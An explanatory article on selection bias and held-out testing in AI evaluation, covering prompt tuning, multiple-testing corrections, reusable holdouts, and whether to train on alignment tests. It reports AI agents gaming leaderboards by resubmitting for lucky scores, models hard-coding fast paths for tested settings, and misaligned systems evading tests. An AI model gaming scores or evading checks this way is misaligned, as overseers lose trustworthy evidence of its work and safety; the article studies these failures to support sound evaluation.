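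SIREN calculates its intervals with a form of the bootstrap. Each question can change the weights when it falls in a scoring half and the final score when it falls in a held-out half. SIREN adds up these effects for each question, then multiplies each total by a random number from a bell curve. It repeats the multiplication 2,000 times to see how much the result varies, without having to run the tuner again.

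The clearest evidence for the method comes from a simulation of equally good prompts tested on the same 500 questions. The best score overstated the true score by 1.5 points with 3 prompts, 3.7 with 20 and 4.0 with 50. (The normal formula, with a correlation calculated from the simulation's settings, gives about 3.6 points for 20.) SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points. When two equally good systems were compared by their best scores, one from 50 prompts and the other from 3, the system with 50 was judged better 94% of the time.

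### SIREN on real questions

Zhang and colleagues then tested SIREN on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam for language models. They used 11 open models, four tuning budgets and two tuners. One tuner was a random search that kept 10 prompts, and the other was DSPy, a prompt-optimization package, which kept 6. The final pool had 1,251 questions for math and 1,101 for law.

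They first compared each method with the expected score of the soft rule. The best score on the whole pool exceeded that expected score by 3.06 points for math with random search, 1.43 for math with DSPy, 1.90 for law with random search and 1.01 for law with DSPy. SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points in the same four groups.

Much of each gap comes from the soft rule itself rather than from a winner's curse. The experiments set τ to 1, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so a prompt that answers 35% of the questions correctly gets only 1.1 times the weight of one that answers 25%. The soft rule is therefore close to a plain average over the shortlist, and the best prompt should beat that average even without luck.

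A later analysis in the same paper therefore gives each method its own target, the expected result of the rule that method uses. The table covers all 176 combinations of subject, tuner, model and budget. The last column counts how often each method was right about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt.

| Method | Average distance from the soft rule (points) | Average error against own target (points) | Average size of error against own target (points) | Correct about tuning |
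|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the whole pool | 1.85 | +0.22 | 0.22 | 165 of 176 |
| Choose on one half, test on the other | 1.67 | −0.66 | 1.28 | 126 of 176 |
| The same, averaged over repeated splits | 1.30 | −0.44 | 0.56 | 148 of 176 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | −0.05 | 0.24 | 165 of 176 |

Measured against its own target, the naive best score did as well as SIREN. The analysis treats each prompt's score on the whole pool as its true score, including any luck in it, so this result doesn't prove that the winner's curse is harmless on real questions. The single split did worst because the pool is small, each job gets only half the questions, and one unlucky division can change the answer.

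In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN's estimate from one tuning run with the average result of ten runs. All ten used the same model and the law questions, with two seeds on each of five development sets. SIREN's estimate was 34.96%, and the prompts from the ten runs averaged 35.20% on fresh questions. The agreement may be partly luck, because the 95% interval for the gap between the single run's soft rule and the ten-run average ran from −2.98 to +1.89 points, too wide to show that the two are interchangeable.

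SIREN would help the invented developer decide how to search for candidates. The 500 fresh requests are a simpler way to certify the winner, and they measure what the developer needs to know about it.

### Three layers of tests

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, shows how held-out tests work when AI agents search for training methods. Five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw the scores and tried again.

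The agents worked to improve the scores on three to five benchmarks for each problem. They saw the names of the benchmarks and the resulting scores, but never the test questions. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method made no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its overall score was zero, so an agent couldn't win by specializing in the others.

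Chen and colleagues used one more benchmark, hidden from the agents, to choose among the top methods on the leaderboard, so it was a selection test for the chosen method. They then audited that method with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and a judge model rates the conversation. No choice depended on those audits, so they are the held-out test for the chosen method.

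On all ten problems, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This result is free of selection bias because the leaderboard didn't include that benchmark. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods reduced the bad behavior for almost every problem and conversation length. The improvements on the hidden benchmark also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. When agents worked with only one benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalize.

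The hidden benchmarks differ in how hard a test they set:

| Problem | Benchmarks the agents tried to improve | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Text-adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, and InstrumentalEval | Other games from MACHIAVELLI |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench and PrivacyLens | Questions from PrivaCI-Bench on a different regulation |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench and JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT, with an unseen kind of jailbreak |
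| Prompt injection | Two sets of injected instructions | InjecAgent, where the model works as an agent with tools |

Testing a method on new games from a familiar collection can show whether it only fits particular games. The results are weaker evidence about whether the model would seek power in an office. The prompt-injection test is more demanding because the model has to resist hidden instructions in a different kind of work.

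Selection bias also affects the study's comparison of agents with people. The study collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the best AI method scored higher than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues caution that the AI figure is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. The methods differed in quality, so the actual bias is probably smaller, but the researchers were also at a disadvantage because they had no chance to test an idea, see its score and improve it. The comparison is therefore better evidence that agents can produce many good methods than that they have better ideas than people.

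Some agents discovered the winner's curse on their own and retested the same model in the hope of a higher score. A monitoring program flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those involved this kind of retesting. One agent described it as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A lucky rerun of a method that already worked reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of these reruns became a reported result.

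Whether a test is held out depends on how the developer uses it. In another experiment from the study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of training an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 and used the Petri audits to pick the best. The winner scored 65%, and the released model scored 72%. Petri was the selection test this time, so the 65% may be inflated.

The study also checked that the new training hadn't damaged the models' general abilities. It rejected a method only if the 95% interval for its score on a capability test lay entirely below the interval for the untrained model. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but every method passed. Because that test had 200 questions, a method would have failed only if its score had dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules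 out a collapse but doesn't certify that the abilities are unchanged. For a certificate, the developer would instead have to show that any harm is below a limit, and a small or noisy test would make passing harder.

### When the held-out cases are different

The 500 fresh requests come from the same population as the old ones, so they can show whether the winner was lucky but not how it behaves outside that population. Testing that requires held-out cases of a different kind, like those in a study of AI-written computer code.

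In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on a graphics chip. Ten of the tasks were scientific and 12 came from cryptography. Each run began with a working program. In every round, the model proposed a new version and the software measured its speed in several settings, such as different problem sizes. The new version replaced the old one if it scored higher, and a wrong answer in any setting reduced the score to zero. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego measured the final program once in a setting that the search had not used.

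In 53 of the 65 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original in the tested settings. In 16 of those 53, or 30%, the gain did not carry over to the held-out setting. Gallego traced the cause of each failure:

| Cause | Cases | Example | Speed in tested settings | Speed in held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program is tuned to the tested settings and slow elsewhere | 9 | Opus 4.7, a cryptographic sum | 8.14× | 0.90× |
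| The program gives wrong answers outside the tested settings | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a cryptographic lookup | 36.5× | Wrong answer |
| The method suits only the tested kind of data or problem size | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorting values into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| The hardware leaves no room for improvement | 2 | Opus 4.7, a wave simulation | 1.26× | 1.00× |

In the first example, the parameter was 2 in every tested setting. Opus 4.7 added a fast path for that value and left a slow one for all others. The held-out setting used 3, and there the new program was slower than the original. Nobody had asked the models to cheat, but the search kept whatever raised the score, and speed in other settings didn't affect it.

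The program is eight times faster when the parameter is 2, and measuring it again in the same settings would confirm that, so this isn't the winner's curse in the narrow sense. Someone who only uses that value would get the full speedup. The error is to claim the speedup for the program in general, and only a held-out test in other settings can expose it.

The 30% figure is rough. With 53 cases, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of about 20% to 44%, and the cases aren't fully independent because the three models worked on the same tasks. All the runs used one type of chip, with one run per model on each task. When Gallego repeated three of the runs, the cryptographic sum again ended up slower in the held-out setting, through a different shortcut, and one of the other gains didn't reappear.

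The count includes two harmless failures, where the hardware was already working at full speed, and leaves out some shortcuts that passed. Three task descriptions revealed the held-out setting by mistake. Four winning programs contained a special path for that setting and easily passed the held-out test. When Gallego reran these tasks without that information, the special paths that had come from the disclosure disappeared. On one task, the winner's held-out speed fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times that of the original program.

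Keeping a held-out case secret doesn't help if it is easy to guess. Models wrote special paths for standard values, such as a 256-bit code length, from public knowledge alone. Problem sizes that weren't powers of two exposed more shortcuts, because the models had prepared for powers of two. A held-out test for harmful requests has the same weakness if it uses well-known jailbreaks, since a developer may have blocked those wordings without making the chatbot safer against new ones.

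The test also has to measure what the developer wants to claim. Eight of the nine programs tuned to the tested settings still gave correct answers in the held-out setting but ran slower than the original, so a test that checked only for correct answers would have passed those eight.

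## Can the same held-out test be used more than once?

The invented developer's chosen candidate failed 10 of its 500 fresh requests, so the developer still has no candidate it can certify. It could try other candidates from the pool on the same requests, repair the failed one and write 500 new requests for it, or repair it and run the old 500 again, which takes the least work. In each case, a test that gives a 95% guarantee when used once can lose most of that guarantee, but the remedies differ.

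### Several candidates on one test

If the developer runs all 20 candidates on the held-out test and allows each to fail up to 4 requests, the chance of certifying an unsafe one can again reach 43%. The developer can prevent this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the candidates, as it did to get the 2.69% bound for the original winner. This works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

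Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned this idea into a general procedure for choosing a model's settings, such as the confidence at which an image classifier lists an object as present. For the chatbots, it works like this:

1. For each candidate, state the hypothesis that its failure rate is above 2%.
2. Calculate a p-value, the chance that a candidate with a failure rate of exactly 2% would have so few failures.
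3. Certify the candidates whose p-values pass a rule that keeps the total chance of any false certification below 5%. Under Bonferroni, each p-value has to be at most 0.25%.

One failure in 500 gives a p-value of 0.05%, and two give 0.259%, which is slightly too high to pass. A candidate can therefore fail at most once. The table shows how this limit depends on the number of candidates, and how often a good system, with a true failure rate of 0.5%, would pass.

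| Candidates tested | Error allowed for each | Failures allowed in 500 | Chance that the good system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4 | 89% |
| 5 | 1% | 3 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1 | 29% |

With 95% confidence, every candidate that passes meets the requirement. The developer can then choose among them by any method, such as looking at the same results again or taking the one that is most helpful on innocent requests. The candidates can share the same 500 requests, because the sum of their chances of wrongly passing is an upper limit on the chance that any of them wrongly passes, whether or not their results are related.

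So the developer doesn't strictly need a separate selection test, but without one it will usually miss a good system unless it tests each candidate on more requests. With 1,000 requests per candidate and 20 candidates, each candidate is allowed at most 8 failures, and the good system passes 93% of the time.

The shares don't have to be equal. If the developer already has a ranking from a selection test, it can give 3% to the winner and 1% each to the next two. The winner can still pass with 4 failures, because that result has a p-value of 2.8%, and the other two can pass with 3 each. Adding the two reserves doesn't lower the winner's limit here, because failures come in whole numbers and the largest allowed number rarely has a p-value of exactly 5%. But the developer has to assign the shares before it sees the held-out results.

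### Testing in a fixed order

Sometimes the developer can avoid dividing the error. Suppose its 20 candidates are one chatbot with 20 filter settings, from strictest to loosest. The strictest is probably the safest but blocks the most innocent requests, so the developer wants the loosest setting it can certify. It tests the strictest setting first, allowing 4 failures. If that setting passes, the developer tests the next one with the same limit, and stops at the first setting that fails.

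This is fixed sequence testing. To certify anything unsafe, the developer has to pass the first unsafe setting in the order, and that happens at most 5% of the time. Later settings don't add to the risk, because the developer reaches them only if that setting has already passed by luck. If the failure counts are 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 and 3, the developer certifies the first four settings and stops, even though the sixth would have passed.

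The method depends on a good order, which the developer must choose without looking at the held-out results. With a bad order, the method is still valid but may certify nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points and divide the error among the starts instead of the candidates. With five starts, each setting may fail 3 times. They found large improvements over Bonferroni with one start and with several.

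A fixed order helps when the developer wants to know how far it can go from a safe starting point. It is less useful for replacing a failed winner, because if the developer orders its candidates by their selection scores and the winner fails, the procedure stops before testing the reserves. Dividing the error as above is better when the developer wants reserves.

### A new version on fresh requests

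Suppose instead that the developer repairs the failed candidate and tests it on 500 new requests. Each attempt is a valid held-out test of the version that takes it. But if the developer keeps going until something passes, the errors accumulate. With a 5% error rate, five attempts and only unsafe versions, the chance of at least one false certification is

$$1-0.95^5=0.226$$

or about 23%. The limit of 4 failures is a little stricter than 5%, so with versions that fail exactly 2% of requests the figure is 13%, which is still too high.

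The developer can prevent this with an error budget, deciding beforehand how much of the 5% to assign to each attempt. The argument behind Bonferroni then applies to attempts instead of candidates. With five attempts at 1%, each would allow 3 failures in 500. If the developer doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can assign 2.5% to the first, 1.25% to the second, and keep halving. The total never exceeds 5%, but the limits for the first five attempts are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 failures.

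Larger tests can make up for the smaller shares. At 1% error, a test of 1,000 requests allows up to 9 failures, and a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes about 97% of the time. The budget also has to cover every attempt, including any that the developer abandons halfway because the results look bad. Otherwise the developer could keep abandoning tests that start badly until one passes by luck.

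### When old results guide the changes

Running the repaired candidate on the old 500 requests is riskier, because the developer may have repaired exactly those 10 failures. Even without a deliberate patch, a developer who makes many small changes and keeps each one that improves the score will gradually collect changes that suit these particular requests.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how fast this can happen with an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions. The attacker knows nothing about the answers:

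1. Submit many lists of random answers and see the score of each.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Every kept list is right slightly more often than chance on this test, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 500 questions and 500 random lists, the best single list would score about 57% because of the ordinary winner's curse, while the vote would score about 71%. Both would score 50% on new questions.

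In general, if someone fixes *k* systems before seeing any results, the largest error on a test of *n* cases grows roughly as √(log *k*/*n*). If each result can influence the next system, the error can grow as √(*k*/*n*). Going from 100 systems to 10,000 doubles log *k* but multiplies *k* by 100, so the possible error grows by a factor of 1.4 when the systems are fixed in advance and by a factor of 10 when they are not.

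### Revealing less about the held-out cases

If the danger comes from what the developer learns, one remedy is to tell it less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The analyst can study one set of cases freely but can reach the held-out set only through the algorithm:

1. The analyst submits a system, and the algorithm calculates its score on both sets.
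2. It compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the score on the open set. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the held-out score with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

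The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here the group is the test set, and its members are the test cases. If no single case has much effect on the answers, the analyst can't use those answers to learn the quirks of the test.

Dwork and colleagues tested holdout reuse on random data. Their training set and holdout each had 10,000 cases, and each case had a random label and 10,000 random attributes. The analyst picked attributes that seemed related to the label in both sets, then built a classifier from the best 500. On an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time, although no classifier could do better than 50% on this data. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 percentage points, which was the threshold used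 in the experiment.

In theory, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set. The budget for large gaps is much tighter. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method, notes that the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the set's size. Because of its large constants, the theorem also requires about 113 million held-out cases to answer 20 questions to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings from the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones, but the proof doesn't cover a developer that does the same.

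The Ladder is simpler. Blum and Hardt designed it for competitions, where participants mainly want to know their best score so far:

1. Choose a step size, such as 1 percentage point.
2. Calculate the error rate of each new submission on the hidden cases.
3. If it beats the previous best by more than the step, publish it, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

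Small lucky gains therefore don't change the published score, which can improve only a limited number of times. Its error grows at most as (log *k*/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, much more slowly than with exact scores. No method can do better than roughly √(log *k*/*n*). A second version sets the step automatically, using the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one so far.

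In a simulation of the voting attack with 4,000 hidden answers, exact scores were badly inflated, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original, but the competition had little overfitting to prevent.

The guarantee is weak for small tests. With 20 submissions and 500 requests, even the best step size allows an error of almost 40 percentage points. The guarantee also weakens if one participant has several accounts, each with its own best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team of AI agents would weaken the guarantee in the same way unless they all shared one Ladder.

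### A reused test that only says pass or fail

These methods are meant to return useful scores, but a certificate requires only a yes or a no, which makes the problem much easier. Suppose an outside tester keeps the 500 requests secret, runs each new version on them and reports only whether it passed. The developer stops at the first pass.

Until a version passes, every answer is "fail". If the developer has decided in advance what it will do after each failed attempt, it submits the same sequence of versions whatever the hidden requests contain, so the answers can't lead it to fit later versions to the quirks of those requests. With five attempts and 1% error allowed for each, the limit is 3 failures in 500, the same as with fresh requests.

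Now suppose the tester also reports the number of failures. There are 497 possible failing results, from 4 to 500, and each could lead to a different second version. After two such answers there could be about 247,000 different third versions. The guarantee has to cover all of them, since the developer might have submitted any one. Dwork and colleagues prove a general rule of this kind for a procedure they call SparseValidate:

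$$P(\text{false pass on attempt } i)\le \ell_i\,\beta_i$$

Here β<sub>i</sub> is the chance that an unsafe version, fixed in advance, would pass, and ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the number of different answer histories that could have come before. If developers learn only whether each version passed, and every version so far has failed, ℓ<sub>i</sub> is 1. If they learn the exact number of failures, ℓ<sub>i</sub> soon becomes so large that the bound is useless. This is a worst case, since few developers would respond to 12 failures and 13 failures with different products, but it explains why revealing a seemingly harmless detail can greatly weaken the bound.

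The drawback is that the developer doesn't learn what went wrong. It can't read the hidden test's transcripts, because they reveal far more than a number, so it has to find and repair failures on a separate set of requests, which it can study as much as it likes.

### Why ImageNet survived years of reuse

Researchers have broken these rules for years, apparently with little harm. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers have tuned image classifiers against the same 50,000 of its test images since the early 2010s. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new ImageNet test of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original process as closely as they could. They used the same approach to build a new test for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection.

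Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. At first sight this looks like severe overfitting. But the models kept almost the same order, and the better ones lost less. The new ImageNet accuracy was approximately

$$\text{new}=1.11\times\text{old}-20.2\%$$

so every point gained on the old test was worth 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it was worth 1.69. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, later models should have lost more, because they came after more years of tuning.

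Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. They assembled three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how readily human workers had recognized the images. Average accuracy was 14 points higher on the easiest version than on the hardest, and 2 points higher on the easiest version than on the original test. They couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount. This wouldn't affect a ranking, but it would matter for a safety limit, which applies to the score itself.

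Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison. Each one splits its test cases into a public part, used to score participants' submissions as they work, and a private part, used to decide the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Since the split is usually random, a difference in difficulty between the two parts can't explain a large gap between the scores.

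They found little overfitting. In the most popular competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores were close, and even among the top 10% of submissions the gap was only about a point. A finer statistical test detected more gaps than chance would produce, mostly among the top submissions, but these gaps were small. Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger average gaps. One had a split that wasn't random, another drew all its cases from seven people, and the other three had very small test sets.

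*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites both studies as showing that overfitting from reuse was, surprisingly, not the main problem.

Researchers have offered several explanations, and all of them may be partly right. Blum and Hardt suggest that people often follow the Ladder without knowing it, by ignoring a new result unless it clearly beats the old one. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that models make much the same mistakes. On average, two ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors had been unrelated. Testing many similar models is less likely to produce a high score by luck than testing many different ones. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues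 that having many categories also helps, because a score then reveals less about the correct answer to each question.

### Why safety tests may be different

The most obvious difference is size. Mania and colleagues calculate that 50,000 test images are enough to measure about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, to within 1 point with 95% confidence. The invented developer's 500 requests aren't enough for even one candidate with a true failure rate of 2%. Its score would be off by more than a point about 7.5% of the time, and 95% confidence allows only 5%. Based on the Kaggle results, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases, 20 times what the developer has, as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting from reuse.

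A small error also matters more in safety testing. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for an image classifier that is right 75% of the time, but it is half the limit for a chatbot that may fail on at most 2% of harmful requests. A safety test with only two outcomes, acceptable and unacceptable, also lacks the protection that ImageNet gets from its 1,000 categories.

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies also describe people, who get tired and submit far fewer ideas than a program can try. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automated searches over a model's training settings and measures how often a lucky score leads the search to select a worse model than one it had already found. This happened in about 40% of the runs. Testing each setting on many different splits of the data, instead of a single holdout, reduced the problem considerably.

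AI agents can also notice that a score is noisy and exploit the noise. In 2026, researchers set teams of four to six Claude agents to work on alignment problems for about 16 hours at a time. The agents made a few hundred submissions per run, and each was scored on a held-out measure and ranked on a leaderboard. One agent concluded that the score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row. On a writing task with an AI judge, all the agents started resubmitting the same work in the hope of a lucky score, so the text barely changed over about 150 submissions. The agents kept pursuing the score when the researchers asked them to do better science.

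Resubmitting a chatbot makes a lucky pass more likely, just as testing many candidates does. If the attempts are independent, a chatbot with a true failure rate of exactly 2% has a 31% chance of passing the invented developer's test at least once in 13 attempts and a 99% chance in 150. Using the same requests every time makes the results vary less, but the model's random choice of words and an inconsistent judge still cause some variation.

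The Ladder doesn't fully solve this, because its guarantee assumes that the same submission always gets the same score. If the judge is noisy, an agent can resubmit until one score beats the previous best by the required step. The scoring system should store the first score and return it for any identical submission, though agents can get around that by making trivial changes to the submission. Averaging the scores of near-duplicates is safer, as is limiting the number of submissions.

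The final result is still valid if the developer keeps one more test that never returns a score during the search. In a small personal project, a programmer gave Claude 20 submissions to a validation set and said that only a separate, hidden test counted. Even so, the last 13 submissions were versions of one algorithm with different random seeds. Claude wasted most of its attempts, but it couldn't inflate its score on the hidden test because it never saw that score.

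## Is choosing a system that passes different from training it to pass?

If the hypothetical developer trains its failed candidate on the old 500 requests, testing it on 500 new ones will show whether the fix extends beyond the requests used in training. New cases help less when a test is meant to detect misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A misaligned system that has learned to behave well in tests may also behave well in new ones.

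Some researchers therefore want developers to keep such tests out of training and use them only to accept or reject finished systems. Others reply that rejecting systems until one passes also fits the result to the test.

### The case for discarding failures

In March 2025 Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, made the case for rejection with a hypothetical developer that has a list of ideas for training an aligned system. His argument has three premises:

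1. Most of the ideas are bad. If the developer trains a system with a random idea from the list, it is aligned 10% of the time.
2. The test is fairly good. Among systems that come from this list, 90% of the aligned ones pass and 90% of the misaligned ones fail.
3. The test is easy to evade. For every misaligned system that fails, there is a very similar system that passes and is still misaligned.

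Suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the score that training optimizes. Training changes a model's internal numbers in many small steps that each tend to improve that score. For a misaligned model that fails, the easiest improvement is probably a small change that makes it pass, since making it aligned would take a much larger one. Almost every system would then pass, but still only 10% would be aligned. MacDermott calls this result likely but not certain, because nobody can be sure which path the training would take.

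Now suppose the developer leaves the test out of training and runs it once at the end. If the system fails, the developer discards it and trains a new one with another random idea. Out of 1,000 systems, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass and 90 of the 900 misaligned ones pass, so half of the systems that pass are aligned. The third premise no longer matters, because the process doesn't search for the small change that would turn a failure into a pass.

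MacDermott uses the analogy of two donors who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and who test people by asking them to translate one sentence. One donor stops strangers in the street, and the first person who can translate the sentence very probably speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence. Passers-by who speak no French look up the translation, so passing the test is almost no evidence that someone speaks French.

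A 50% chance of alignment is far too low to certify a system as safe, and that figure depends heavily on how many of the ideas work. If only 1% of them do, and aligned systems are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. MacDermott gives this example himself and concedes that testing would help little in that case. He was arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only stop development or train against the detector.

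More tests would help if their errors were independent. A second test as good as the first would raise the 50% to 90%. In the harder case, getting above 50% would take seven independent tests. But independence is doubtful, because a system that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass all seven.

### Choosing can go too far as well

MacDermott accepts that real developers don't search at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. He still thinks this is closer to random search than to training on the test, and ImageNet gives his view some support because it remained useful through years of reuse.

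Looking for the highest score brings in Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as one instance of the law and studies it in a very simple model:

$$M=G+\xi$$

Here *M* is the score, *G* is the true quality and ξ is the error. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the shrinkage formula applies, so a higher score always predicts higher quality and searching harder keeps helping. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, the highest scores come mostly from errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that among the top scores, quality can fall as the score rises.

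*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the strong form of the law. In the weak form, the correlation between score and quality fades to zero at the highest scores, so further searching is useless but harmless. With the ordinary winner's curse, the top scorer is still the best choice, but under strong Goodhart effects it can be worse than a system picked at random.

None of this requires training on the test. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) represents optimization as keeping only the cases that score above a threshold and then raising the threshold, regardless of how the scores were produced. Discarding failures while raising the pass mark fits this description.

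*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with a small example in which a language model can give three answers to a prompt. A reward model, a program that scores answers during training, bases 60% of its score on how acceptable the answer really is and 40% on an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
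|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On the model's usual answers, the reward correlates strongly with true acceptability (0.88). But the worst answer has the highest reward, so training that maximizes the reward will make the model give that answer more and more often.

The same thing happens when someone only chooses among finished answers, as these averages show:

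| Way of choosing | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| Take one answer at random | 0.74 |
| Discard answers until one has a reward above 0.6 | 0.88 |
| Take the best of 4 by reward | 0.84 |
| Take the best of 20 by reward | 0.73 |
| Take the best of 100 by reward | 0.47 |
| Always give the answer with the highest reward | 0.40 |

A moderate pass mark works well because it removes the mediocre answer B and rarely lets C through. Taking the highest-scoring of 100 answers is almost as bad as maximizing the reward directly, because C appears at least once in 87% of sets that size. So MacDermott's conclusion holds for a fixed pass mark whose error rates the developer has measured, but not for picking the highest scorer from a large pool, even if no candidate has trained on the test.

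### When training on the test could be better

Several people replied to MacDermott that both methods change which systems the developer ends up with, and that nothing makes the original mix of systems special. One long reply used Bayes' rule in the form of odds. If *A* means that a system is aligned, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{not }A\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid A)}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}$$

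The first fraction on the right measures how well the test separates aligned systems from misaligned ones. The second measures how common aligned systems are before the final test. Training on the test will usually make the first fraction smaller, but it may make the second larger, and the outcome depends on the product. The numbers below are invented, apart from the first two rows, which are MacDermott's case:

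| Effect of training | Aligned before final test | Aligned systems that pass | Misaligned systems that pass | Aligned among systems that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't train on the test | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Systems learn only to evade the test | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Some systems become aligned and some learn to evade | 40% | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| Most systems become aligned, but the test becomes useless | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
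| Training favors dishonest systems | 10% | 50% | 100% | 5% |

In the fourth row, the final test is worthless, but the developer is still better off than if it had discarded failures. The last row could describe a test that rewards a model for admitting few mistakes. Such a test would fail an honest model that admits its small flaws and pass a dishonest one that admits nothing.

The reply also questions whether MacDermott's third premise settles the matter. Even if a finished misaligned system is very close to one that passes, the test might be hard to evade early in training, when the model is weak. If good behavior learned early tends to last, training on the test at that stage could raise the share of aligned systems. The reply offers no evidence that it does last, so this is only a possibility.

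A developer that has trained its systems on the test can't tell from the results whether the second or fourth row of the table describes them. Every system passes in both rows, but 10% are aligned in one and 60% in the other. Only a different test could distinguish the two cases. Training on a test may be a good way to improve a system, but the developer then needs other evidence that the system is safe.

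Another researcher proposed a compromise for tests that look for bad intentions inside a model. Developers would build many such tests, train on almost none of them, use some to guide development, and reserve the best ones to warn of problems. Replying to a similar suggestion, a skeptic argued that trial and error is unreliable here because when the warning signs disappear, developers usually can't tell whether they have removed the problem or only the signs. Keeping some tests in reserve helps with this if they detect problems the others would miss.

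### Discarded systems are evidence

MacDermott's calculation assumes that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. Commenters doubted this because the same people usually come up with all the ideas, and successive training runs may differ in only a few settings. If alignment is hard in general, all the ideas may fail together.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer's whole approach is sound. If it is, each idea has a 20% chance of working; otherwise, none of them works. A random idea still has a 10% chance of working, and the test still gives the right answer 90% of the time.

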